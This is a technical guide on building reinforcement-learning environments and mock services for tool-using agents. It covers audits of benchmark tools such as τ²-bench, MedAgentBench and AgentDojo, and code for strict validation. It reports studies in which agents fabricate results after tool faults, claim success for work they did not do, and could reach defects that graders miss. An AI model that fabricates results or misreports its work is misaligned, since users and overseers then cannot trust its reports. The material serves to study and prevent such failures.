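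Nested JSON may also play a part. Pi's format requires the model to write a list of objects containing long stretches of code as escaped text. The invented keys appear just after such a stretch, when the model must either close the object or start another field. Ronacher suspects the model is least certain at that point. But the older models handled the same format without adding keys, so nesting can at most have exposed a weakness that the newer models already had. According to Pi's release notes for version 0.64.0, the edit tool used to take a single edit, and Pi still converts calls in that older form before validating them. This makes it convenient to run the same sessions with the older schema, which would show how much the nesting matters.

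The long conversation also matters, since a fresh request never triggered the failure and removing old thinking halved the failure rate. This is compatible with the other explanations, because a habit from training could appear when the context is long.

### The experiment that would settle it

Testing whether leniency causes invalid calls would require training the same model on the same tasks and schema, once with tools that ignore unknown fields and once with tools that refuse them. Each version would need several runs, since chance can make an unpenalized habit grow or fade. Every run should apply the same small penalty per turn. Otherwise, a model could retry a refused call without penalty, which would often leave the strict version with no more training signal than the lenient one, and the experiment might find no difference only because retries went unpenalized.

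The trainers would then test both models in long sessions on an unfamiliar edit tool like Pi's and count the invalid calls before any repair. If leniency is the cause, the model trained on lenient tools should add many more invalid fields than the other. If the cause is overfitting to one schema, both models should add them, and training on a variety of schemas should help more than strictness.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Choi and colleagues changed the reward, and Kim and colleagues changed how much information the harness gave the model, but neither study varied how strict the tools were. A well-funded university group could afford to run the experiment, at least on small models, since the main experiments of Kim and colleagues, with 24 training configurations for each of two models, took about 1,800 hours on H200 chips. Only Anthropic could run the test on Opus 4.8.

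## How missing errors teach agents to assume success

A mock service can check every argument strictly and still carry out every valid call, with no dropped requests or database locks. An agent that trains on it can learn to write correct calls, but it never has a reason to check whether those calls worked.

### Why checking doesn't pay

After `refund_order` returns "success", a careful agent could call a second tool, such as `get_refund`, to confirm that the refund exists. If every refund goes through, this check can't raise the reward, and it lowers the reward if the trainers penalize extra turns.

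Suppose the agent attempts the refund task eight times under GRPO, three of the rollouts include the check, and each extra turn lowers the reward by 0.05. In the second row of the table, the mock returns "success" but loses the first refund. In the three rollouts with the check, the agent finds no refund and sends the request again, using two extra turns per rollout.

| What the mock does | Reward, no check | Reward, check | Advantage, no check | Advantage, check |
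| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays every refund | 1 | 0.95 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Loses the first refund | 0 | 0.90 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

The first row shows a side effect of the small turn penalty, which helps train out malformed calls on a strict mock. If the mock never fails, the penalty also trains the agent to stop checking. Without the penalty, training would neither encourage nor discourage the check.

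The second row applies only if the grader inspects the mock's database. A grader that read only the transcript would probably give the five unchecked rollouts full marks for a refund the customer never received.

If no call fails during training, the agent never practices retrying after an error. Training doesn't penalize retries either, because no rollout contains a reaction to a failure. The agent's response to its first real timeout therefore depends on what it learned elsewhere.

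Training punishes honest reports of failure when every task is solvable. Agents sometimes give up during training, and a rollout that ends with "I couldn't issue the refund" scores 0, while successful rollouts score 1.

In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, warns about a common way that harnesses hide errors by accident. When a call takes too long, the harness returns a default value instead of raising an error. The model then learns that some actions "always succeed instantly" and never learns to retry. If a stock lookup times out and the harness returns 0, the agent can't tell whether the item is out of stock or the lookup failed.

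The same guide describes a mock sales database that sometimes returned data several minutes old. When the agent checked the database and made sensible decisions from stale data, it was punished, so it learned to avoid the correct workflow. Auriel W bases these claims on years of reading agent transcripts and gives no measurements.

### Nine kinds of fault on a real file system

Two studies from late 2026 measured what agents do when their tools fail. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a testbed with real files and permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They gave four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) eight tools and 30 tasks. Each task had a known answer and a built-in way to work around the fault.

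In each run, the testbed made one chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults were transient, so a retry had an even chance of working. Others were persistent, and every retry failed or returned the same bad data. Another language model compared each final answer with the truth and marked it as correct, an honest failure (the agent said it had no result) or a fabrication (the agent asserted a result it never obtained).

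In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents recovered correctly 45.6% of the time and fabricated an answer 17.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4 did best on both measures, with 68% correct recovery and 6% fabrication, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst, with 19% and 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered correctly in 63% of its runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but fabricated an answer in 19%, more than three times as often.

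| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial data | Same problem | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same problem | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
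| Command exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data stands out, and 38.3% is probably an underestimate of the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. In some of those runs, for example, the reply already had only one row.

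Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, though the margin is modest. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%.

Better evidence comes from a second experiment that changed only the reply to the same failing call in the same task. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was a refusal. The difference almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a refusal.

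Most of the agents that fabricated had not retried. When faults were persistent, 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call ended in fabrication, compared with 7.0% of runs with three or more retries. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact and bases its answer on it.

These figures don't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A partial result comes back as a successful reply and doesn't count as a visible failure, so every partial-data run without some other visible failure falls in the low-retry group. When a tool openly denied access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried. For partial and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues counted repeats of the faulty call itself. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, which left too few other runs to show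 whether repeating helps.

### Whether agents notice a fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes noticing a fault from recovering from it. The study tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services keep real state. The models formed three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with a standard model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

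Three of the four faults were explicit, so the agent received an error: a timeout, a missing tool, or a renamed parameter. The fourth was silent. The call worked and the reply looked normal, but it contained a wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Each fault occurred once, and later calls behaved normally.

Kraishan analysed 1,694 trials, of which 384 had no fault. A language model read what the agent wrote after the faulty reply and judged whether the agent had treated that reply as a problem. The last column of the table gives the share of trials that ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model.

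| Condition | Trials | Agent noticed a problem | Same end state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

(The 26.8% comes from the 306 fault-free trials in which the call under review had succeeded.)

Agents noticed explicit faults 91.3% of the time overall. The rates for the three types of fault are almost identical, even though a timeout needs only a retry and a missing tool needs a new plan. The agents seem to respond to the presence of an error message more than to anything else about the fault.

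The recovery figures are harder to interpret because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Given that baseline, only the missing tool clearly did damage. The wrong value looks harmless in that column because the fault changed the reply but not the service's records. An agent that read a wrong account balance and passed it on to the user would still count as recovered.

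The noticing rates also have a weakness, because an agent that spotted a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The language model's judgments matched a human's in 86% of the trials that both coded.

### A total computed from half the rows

One fabrication that Kaynar and colleagues report shows why silent faults are harder to handle. An agent had to find total revenue, which was $48,750. The read returned only half of the rows, and the agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

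With invented monthly figures that give the same totals, the agent's view would be:

```json
{"rows": [["Jan", 9500], ["Feb", 8000], ["Mar", 7500], ["Apr", 7000]]}
```

The file also holds May to August, worth another $16,750. With an explicit fault, the reply would have been something like this:

```json
{"error": "Permission denied: sales.csv"}
```

The agent only has to read the second reply to handle it sensibly. In the first, the rows are real, the format is correct and the addition is right, but the agent's own phrase "across all rows" is false. To catch that, the agent would need an independent idea of how many rows to expect, which it could get from a separate call that counts the lines in the file. On a mock that never truncates anything, the count always matches, so the check uses a turn without any benefit.

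The usual remedies don't help much here either. Repeating the read would return the same four rows, because the fault is persistent. Kaynar and colleagues tried a program that compared the agent's answer with the tool's output. It didn't reduce fabrication on partial data (40.7% with the program, 38.3% without), because the answer does follow from the rows the agent received.

Instructions also failed to fix the problem in both studies. A prompt that told agents never to invent data cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but the rate on partial data was still 40%. When Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, they noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without the instruction.

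Studies of whether reasoning helps have produced results that seem to conflict but can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning before each action, and found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% without it. Kraishan compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, which also differ in training, and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. Neither result supports the assumption that a reasoning model will catch bad data by itself.

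Agents sometimes trust a tool over what they already know. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers corrupted a search tool's results, and agents repeated the false result in 56.4% of cases even on questions they answered correctly without the tool. When the corruption was cruder, such as a result identifying "11" as the German chancellor, agents still adopted the false answer in more than 10% of runs.

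Real tools produce silent faults without anyone injecting them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, found that truncated results and missing metadata can lead agents to claim more than their evidence supports.

### Whether training causes the habit

Neither of the two main studies shows that training with tools that always succeed caused any of this. Kaynar et al. and Kraishan both tested finished models and didn't vary how the models were trained.

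The results only partly fit the theory. Models that had never met a failed call should also do badly with explicit errors, yet Kraishan's agents noticed nine in ten of them. Their training may have included plenty of error messages but few silent faults, or they may have learned about error messages from the code and documentation in their pre-training data.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate 6,050 examples of looking up places, phone numbers and ticket prices, all of which ended in success. They then tested it on tasks where a necessary tool returned an error and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to say the task couldn't be done.

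The original model did this 12.2% of the time. After 200 steps of training on the clean examples, it did so 0.3% of the time. A version that also trained on examples with faults reached 99.3%. In one transcript, a distance tool returned "The tool is not available", but the model trained on clean examples replied that it had used the tool and that the distance was 10343.2.

Lv and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, using only solvable tasks. The resulting model often identified the error but still made up an answer. In one case it wrote that the tool was unavailable, then proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters". They attribute this behaviour to the reward, which was given for correct answers but not for declining to answer.

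This is decent evidence that training only on successes can stop an agent from reporting failure. However, it comes from one small model, which imitated fixed examples rather than practising on a mock API. The original model also already failed to decline in 88% of the impossible tasks, so the clean examples made an existing problem worse.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), extra training on successful examples slightly improved how agents dealt with earlier mistakes in a workflow, but training on examples of recovery helped far more. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentRobustBench* that training on misspelt requests and confusing tool descriptions made a small model better at retrying after runtime errors, even though its training included no such errors. So the absence of failed calls in training can't be the only thing that determines whether an agent retries.

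There are at least two other plausible causes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pre-training produces some false statements even from error-free text, because a model can't infer arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

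The other cause is grading. Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.2 by guessing and 0 by admitting it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think this is why confident errors survive later training. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

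Agents also overstate their work when no tool has failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. An agent can't have received bad data from a file it never opened, so faulty tools can't explain those reports.

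Agents still check their work. According to *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents working on a command line tried to verify 99.5% of their complete solutions, but the checks missed nearly four in ten of the wrong ones. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports of completion and found only one in which the agent had read nothing back. In six of the others, the agent looked for its result, found nothing, and reported success anyway.

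Adding realistic faults to a mock therefore won't fix the habit if the grader stays the same. Suppose a builder adds a fault that makes a task impossible, and the grader still gives zero for an honest report of failure. If an invented answer occasionally passes the grader, the rollouts where it passes are the only ones in the group with a positive advantage, so the new fault trains the agent to fabricate.

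## Auditing a mock service for false success and unenforced rules

Before adding realistic failures to a mock, a builder should find out which failures it already hides. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents an audit for this and applies it to 34 tools from four published benchmarks for AI agents. The audit treats the text an agent can read about a tool as a contract and checks whether the tool's code fulfils it. It found at least one violation in each benchmark.

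Earlier audits mostly examined tasks and graders. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, for example, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. That kind of audit relies on the tools' records being correct, whereas Bellibatlu and colleagues test whether they are. They audit benchmarks, but their method suits training environments equally well, because those have the same parts.

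### From a description to checkable clauses

One of the audited tools, `refuel_data`, adds mobile data to a customer's phone line and bills the customer for it. It comes from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tests customer-service agents for an airline, an online shop and a phone company.

The auditor starts by collecting everything the agent can read about the tool: the prompt, the tool's schema and replies, and its docstring (the description a programmer writes inside the function). According to the docstring of `refuel_data`, the tool checks that the line is active and that the customer owns it, and raises an error if either check fails. Rules that appear only in code comments or log messages don't count, because the agent never sees them.

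The auditor then rewrites each promise as a clause that a program can check. There are several kinds:

- A precondition must hold before the call, or the tool must refuse.
- An effect must appear in the records after a successful call.
- A frame clause requires everything else in the records to stay the same.
- An effective argument must make a difference to the records when its value changes.
- An invariant must hold after any series of permitted calls.
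- A success signal defines which replies count as reporting success.

In simplified form, the clause for the first check on `refuel_data` looks like this:

```yaml
pre.line_active:
  source: docstring, line 613
  quote: "Line status must be Active"
  check: before the call, the line has status Active
  otherwise: raise ValueError and change nothing
```

A program checks that the quoted words appear at the cited line, which makes it harder for an auditor to invent a promise. Auditors may add clauses that have no source text, but they must label them, and these clauses can't support a main finding.

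Turning a sentence into a check takes judgement. To test how consistent that judgement is, Bellibatlu and colleagues had two sets of AI sessions write clauses for the same tools. On the tools where one set worked without seeing any earlier contract, the results agreed in 98 of 99 comparisons. Both sets used the same family of models, so both could misread a sentence in the same way, and the test doesn't show that two people would agree as often.

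### Snapshot, call, snapshot

To test a clause, a program copies the mock's records, makes one call, copies the records again and compares the two. This is a minimal version in Python:

```python
import copy

def probe(make_env, tool, args):
    env = make_env()                      # a fresh mock for every call
    before = copy.deepcopy(env.state)
    reply, error = None, None
    try:
        reply = env.call(tool, args)
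    except Exception as e:
        error = e
    return before, copy.deepcopy(env.state), reply, error

before, after, reply, error = probe(make_env, "refuel_data",
    {"customer_id": "C1003", "line_id": "L1009", "gb_amount": 40.0})

assert isinstance(error, ValueError)      # the tool should refuse
assert after == before                    # and leave the records alone
```

The full checker generates its own calls, using values from the mock's data. It makes one call that satisfies every precondition and, for each precondition, one call that breaks it. For each argument that should affect the result, it makes several calls that differ only in that argument.

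The `refuel_data` test requested 40 GB for line L1009, which belongs to customer C1003 and is suspended. The tool should have rejected the request, but it raised the line's extra data from 0 to 40 GB, created a draft bill for $80, and returned "Successfully added 40.0 GB of data for line L1009 for $80.00". The code includes a check that the line is active, but the check is commented out.

The same call also broke a rule in τ²-bench's written policy for the phone company, which lets a customer add at most 2 GB. The tool accepted twenty times that. Its docstring doesn't list the limit among its checks, so this isn't a breach of the contract. A builder would still want to know, because an agent could exceed the limit without ever getting an error.

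Each clause gets one of three verdicts: conforms, violates or untestable. A violation counts as a finding only after a person has read the code and confirmed it.

### Six classes of defect

Bellibatlu and colleagues sort violations into six classes. They found cases of the first four in the published benchmarks but none of the last two, so the table's examples of those two are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
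| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom effect | The reply reports success, but none of the promised effects took place | A medical benchmark confirms orders that it never stores |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call it should refuse, or returns an error but changes the records anyway | A suspended phone line gets more data |
| Ignored argument | Changing an argument makes no difference to the records | A car rental has no end time, whatever the agent asks for |
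| Partial effect | Some of the promised effects take place and others don't | Cancelling a flight booking doesn't free its seats |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls add up to an impossible state | Several small refunds add up to more than the order cost |
| Reset leak | Data from one attempt survives into the next | A new rollout starts with the order already refunded |

A phantom effect is the clearest kind of false success. A partial effect usually produces a false success too. Unlike a partial failure, a partial effect is permanent. Retrying won't help because the code for the missing effect doesn't exist or doesn't work.

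The classes can overlap, and some cases are disputable. In τ²-bench, the tool that suspends a phone line requires a reason, which it writes to a log but doesn't store with the line. Bellibatlu and colleagues list this only as a candidate, because whether it violates the docstring depends on how one reads it.

### Medical orders that were never stored

The phantom effect comes from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 300 tasks built from the anonymised records of 100 hospital patients. Half of the tasks require a change to the records, such as ordering a blood test or a dose of potassium.

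When an agent asks to read a record, the program passes the request to a real medical-records server. When the agent sends an order, the program checks only that the order is valid JSON, replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", and sends nothing to the server. Jiang and colleagues explain that this avoids having to restart the server between tasks, since it takes about 90 seconds to start. But the agent isn't told, in its prompt or its tool descriptions, that its orders never reach the server.

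The grader relies on the same confirmation message. It searches the transcript for that message, then inspects the order that the agent wrote. It doesn't check the server for the order in any of the 150 tasks that involve one. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, measure how often a model wrote the expected request, not how often an order would have gone through.

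In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models 1,000 times on 50 of the tasks. The agents sent 189 requests for services such as tests and referrals, but none of them were on the server afterwards. When the researchers sent the agents' orders to the server directly, it rejected those sent to one of the addresses the agents had used, although the agents had received the usual confirmation.

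A mock like this would be worse to train on than one where every call works and checking only wastes a turn. An agent that looked up its order would find nothing, even though the order was correct and the grader would reward it. The agent might send the order again and use another of its eight turns. Training could also teach it that a missing record doesn't matter.

Researchers still use the benchmark. One study, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), handles the limitation sensibly by describing the agents' orders as proposals instead of completed actions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) removes the limitation by running each task in its own container with its own records server, where an order creates a real entry. This also removes the need to reset the server between tasks, but it requires starting many containers.

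### Arguments that change nothing

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. It has 25 tools that change records, and Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote contracts for all of them. At least five don't match their descriptions:

- `update_scheduled_transaction` can make a payment recurring but can't stop it from recurring.
- `update_user_info` contains the same kind of mistake.
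- `reserve_car_rental` mentions the end time in its success message but leaves it out of the booking.
- `invite_user_to_slack` takes an email address for the invitation and never uses it.
- `cancel_calendar_event` marks an event as cancelled, but the event still appears in the calendar, contrary to the docstring.

The first mistake is easy to make in Python. The faulty pattern looks like this:

```python
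if recurring:
    transaction.recurring = recurring
```

If the agent passes `recurring=False`, Python skips the second line, but the tool still reports that it updated the payment. The same pattern also ignores zeros and empty strings. Writing `if recurring is not None:` fixes the bug.

The count of five defective tools out of 25 is a minimum, because three others crashed the checker and the 17 that passed may contain defects it missed. The code shows a defect in one of the three that crashed it, `add_calendar_event_participants`. Its description says that it emails new participants, but the tool has no access to an inbox. The rate applies only to AgentDojo. The researchers included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew of defects there, and they checked only five tools in the fourth benchmark, MM-ToolSandbox.

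MM-ToolSandbox, too, has a payment tool that ignores an argument. The tool's documentation describes a choice of sort order in two places, but the code never passes the choice on.

### What the audit misses

The checker is much better at confirming defects than at finding them. Bellibatlu and colleagues found seven of their eight main cases by reading code and the eighth with a simple scan of the source. Running the tools confirmed most of these cases but discovered none. It revealed an unsuspected defect, the cancelled calendar event, only in a later check of 12 more AgentDojo tools.

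The scan looks for five patterns without running anything:

- a function that changes records and always returns the same success message
- a check that somebody has commented out
- an argument that appears only in a log message or in the reply
- a test like `if recurring:` on an argument that can validly be false or zero
- a pair of functions, such as book and cancel, where the second never touches a field that the first one sets

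The scan raised 23 flags on 49 tools. Nine were false alarms, and the other 14 identified 14 of the 17 places where the researchers had confirmed a defect. These figures overstate the scan's accuracy, because the researchers had designed several of the patterns after seeing the defects. The scan also missed both faulty calendar tools. Still, reading 23 flags takes little time, and a builder can run such a scan before writing any clauses.

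To measure what the full checker misses, the researchers inserted 51 defects into working tools:

| Inserted defect | Number | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success without any effect | 7 | 5 |
| Unenforced precondition | 7 | 1 |
| Ignored argument | 21 | 4 |
| Partial effect | 8 | 1 |
| Broken invariant | 8 | 0 |

It caught 11 of the inserted changes, missed 33 and gave no usable verdict on the rest. In 29 of the 33 misses, the auditors had written a clause that covered the defect, but no test call exposed it. Some of these changes may have had no effect. Many clauses, including 96 of 180 in τ²-bench, were also untestable because no test call reached the state they describe.

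False alarms were rarer. All 25 flags raised on inserted defects were correct, but the checker also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to trigger false alarms. In one of these, a call set a passenger's baggage to the number of bags already on the booking. The booking didn't change, so the service appeared to have ignored the argument.

A violation is therefore worth investigating, but a clean result proves very little. Someone auditing their own mock can do better than these figures, because most of the misses came from poor test calls. The builder knows which states matter and can add them to the mock's data, such as a suspended line, a fully refunded order, or a customer with no card on file, then write the difficult test calls by hand.

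### From a defect to a score

A defect in a tool doesn't necessarily affect anyone's score. Bellibatlu and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A task is exposed if its grader reads a record that the defect could have corrupted.
- An attempt reaches the defect if it calls the faulty tool in the circumstances that trigger it.
- A verdict changes if the grader decides differently than it would have with a correct tool.

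The number of tasks a defect exposes can be of little use on its own. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the grader compares the whole database with the expected one, so a defect anywhere in the database exposes all 50 tasks. The count is more informative for the phone company tasks, because their graders check specific facts. The missing check in `refuel_data` exposes 1,135 of the 2,285 tasks in the full generated set, though the benchmark normally uses only 114 tasks from that set.

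To see whether attempts reach the defects, the researchers replayed five reference solutions for `refuel_data` and five for the airline tool that doesn't free seats. None reached either defect. For `refuel_data`, they also checked all 2,285 reference solutions. Of these, 1,120 add data to a line, all with the same call, and the line is always active.

The researchers then modified those 1,120 solutions to trigger the defect. Each modified version suspends the line, adds the data, and then resumes the line. The grader gave full marks to all 1,120. After they restored the missing check, the tool no longer added data to a suspended line, and all 1,120 failed. A simpler version that left the line suspended was less informative. With that version, 312 attempts passed with the faulty tool and failed with the repaired one, but the other 808 failed with both because a suspended line breaks other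 things that the grader checks.

So the grader can't detect this defect when an agent triggers it in this way. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would do so, because the researchers wrote the paths themselves, one for each suitable task. An agent in training would also have little reason to learn this detour, which takes two extra calls and gains nothing. The missing check would matter more in a task that starts with a suspended line. An agent would be even more likely to exploit a defect that saves it work, such as a refund tool that doesn't require proof of purchase.

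Someone training an agent can measure how often real rollouts reach a known defect, which the audit couldn't do. If the harness logs each call together with the state before it, a program can check the logs against the precondition clauses and count these cases. Test runs with deliberately bad agents can add cases that ordinary rollouts rarely produce.

Exposure has no clear meaning for MedAgentBench because the grader never checks the record that the order should have created. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that graders check the stored records instead of the tool's success message.

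### When a simplification is harmless

Every mock simplifies, so an auditor needs a way to tell a reasonable shortcut from a defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless if the agent can read about it, whatever the maintainers intended. Jiang and colleagues chose their shortcut and described it in their paper, but it still counts as a defect because the agent receives a message that contradicts it. In τ²-bench's airline code, the log message "Seats release not implemented!!!" doesn't make the simplification harmless either, because no agent sees the log.

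A tool can also pass the test. Another airline tool changes a customer's flights without updating the flight database, as a comment in the code notes. The researchers don't count this as a defect, because the agent is never told that the database will be updated.

By this standard, correcting a tool's description is as good a repair as correcting its code. That's reasonable for a benchmark, because an agent that knows a tool doesn't check something can act on that knowledge, and its score then reflects how it used accurate information.

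This audit isn't enough for training, because it compares a tool with its own description and never with the real service. If a builder changed the refund stub's description to "always returns success and stores nothing", the stub would pass, and an agent could practise on it for weeks without ever seeing a refusal. Anyone training an agent for a real payment company should therefore also take clauses from that company's documentation. "The shop can't refund a payment twice" is a precondition even if the mock's author never wrote it down. The audit also doesn't look for replies that reveal too much, since extra data doesn't contradict the tool's description.

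### Rules left to the agent on purpose

Some benchmarks leave rules unenforced to find out whether the agent will follow them anyway. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the best-known example, *τ-bench* (the predecessor of τ²-bench), around written company policies. The code enforces some of these rules, so an agent that tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile gets an error. Other rules are only in the policy. For example, the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues compare this to the freedom human agents have in their jobs.

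The airline policy warns the agent about this twice, after the rules on changing flights and after those on cancellation. Both times, it states that the API "does not check these for the agent" and that the agent "must make sure the rules apply before calling the API".

τ²-bench kept these warnings, with slightly different wording for cancellations, and added a similar one for the phone company: the tool that sends a customer a payment request "will not check if the bill is overdue". The policy's section on adding data has no such warning. The two benchmarks therefore treat their rules in quite different ways:

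| Rule | What the agent can read | What the tool does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cancellation must meet certain conditions | The rule, and a warning that the tool doesn't check it | Doesn't check |
| A bill must be overdue before a payment request | The rule, and a warning that the tool doesn't check it | Doesn't check |
| A customer can add at most 2 GB of data | The rule | Accepted 40 GB |
| A line must be active before a customer adds data | A statement that the tool checks it | Doesn't check |
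| An order must have arrived before an exchange | The rule | Returns an error |

Only the fourth row is a defect by the audit's standard. The first two are fair tests of obedience. The third is ambiguous, because the agent knows the rule but cannot know whether the tool would stop a violation.

Written rules affect how agents behave. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

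Testing whether an agent follows unenforced rules also requires a grader that can detect violations. The grader in τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so it will catch a cancellation that the policy forbids, but not a skipped step that leaves the database unchanged. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before making a change, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return an item without asking and still receive full marks. If breaking a rule leaves no trace in the records, the grader has to check the conversation as well.

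The expected answers have to obey the rules too. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up version of τ-bench's airline tasks, some of the original answers broke the policy, for example by cancelling flights that agents weren't allowed to cancel. A strict tool would have exposed these mistakes by returning an error when the answers were run.

Leaving rules to the agent also requires a policy with only one reasonable reading. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for ambiguities in τ²-bench's policies and tested three models on the tasks. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, which leaves open whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Ambiguities like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. The models succeeded on 37% of their attempts at those seven, compared with 51% on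 the others, and their results varied more between attempts.

Cao also listed two ambiguities in the shop's policy, but they affected none of its 114 tasks. Cao's explanation is that the tools resolve them. One ambiguity is whether a customer can cancel an order after changing the items in it. The policy's section on changing items rules this out, but the tool would block the cancellation anyway, because the change gives the order a new status. Cao counted 32 checks in the shop's tools and 18 in the airline's. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the checks, because it covers only two sets of tasks and the airline's rules are also more complicated.

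When a rule is ambiguous and no check enforces it, training rewards the agent for guessing what the answer's writer meant. Sometimes no single guess fits every task. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised all seven affected tasks but did not change the policy. In one of them the agent should now allow the upgrade followed by a change of flight, and in another it should refuse. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy, which would settle both tasks and any written later.

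## Writing strict argument validation and useful error messages

Once an audit has shown which rules a mock ignores, developers have to add checks that decide whether to accept a call and error replies that give the agent the reason for a refusal. A mock that refuses calls the real service would accept misleads the agent about the service, just as one that accepts invalid calls does.

### Eight layers of checks for a refund

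It helps to arrange the checks in layers, starting with the text of the call and ending with the shop's records. The table shows these layers for `refund_order`, using order A-1001, for which a customer paid $40. Each bad call passes the checks in every layer above its own.

| Layer | Bad call | Reason for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Well-formed JSON | `{"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": 4000` | The closing bracket is missing |
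| 2. Known tool | `issue_refund`, with valid arguments | No tool has this name |
| 3. Required and unknown fields | No `currency`, or an extra `notify=true` | The fields don't match the schema |
| 4. Types, without conversion | `amount="4000"` | The amount is text |
| 5. Ranges and formats | `amount=-4000`, or `currency="dollars"` | The type is right but the value is impossible |
| 6. Existing records | `order_id="A-9999"` | The shop has no such order |
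| 7. Rules across fields | `order_id="A-1001"` with `currency="eur"` | The customer paid for this order in dollars |
| 8. Preconditions | A correct $40 refund, sent a second time | Nothing remains to refund |

The tool schema can handle layers 3 to 5. Tool schemas use JSON Schema, a standard format for describing JSON data. This version for the refund tool adds limits on the values:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
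  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount":   {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "currency": {"enum": ["usd", "eur", "gbp"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A short Python function can run all eight layers, with the `jsonschema` library checking the schema:

```python
import json
from jsonschema import Draft202012Validator

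def find_error(raw, schemas, orders):
    try:                                                     # layer 1
        call = json.loads(raw)
        name, args = call["name"], call["arguments"]
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        return "invalid_json", "Send a JSON object with name and arguments."
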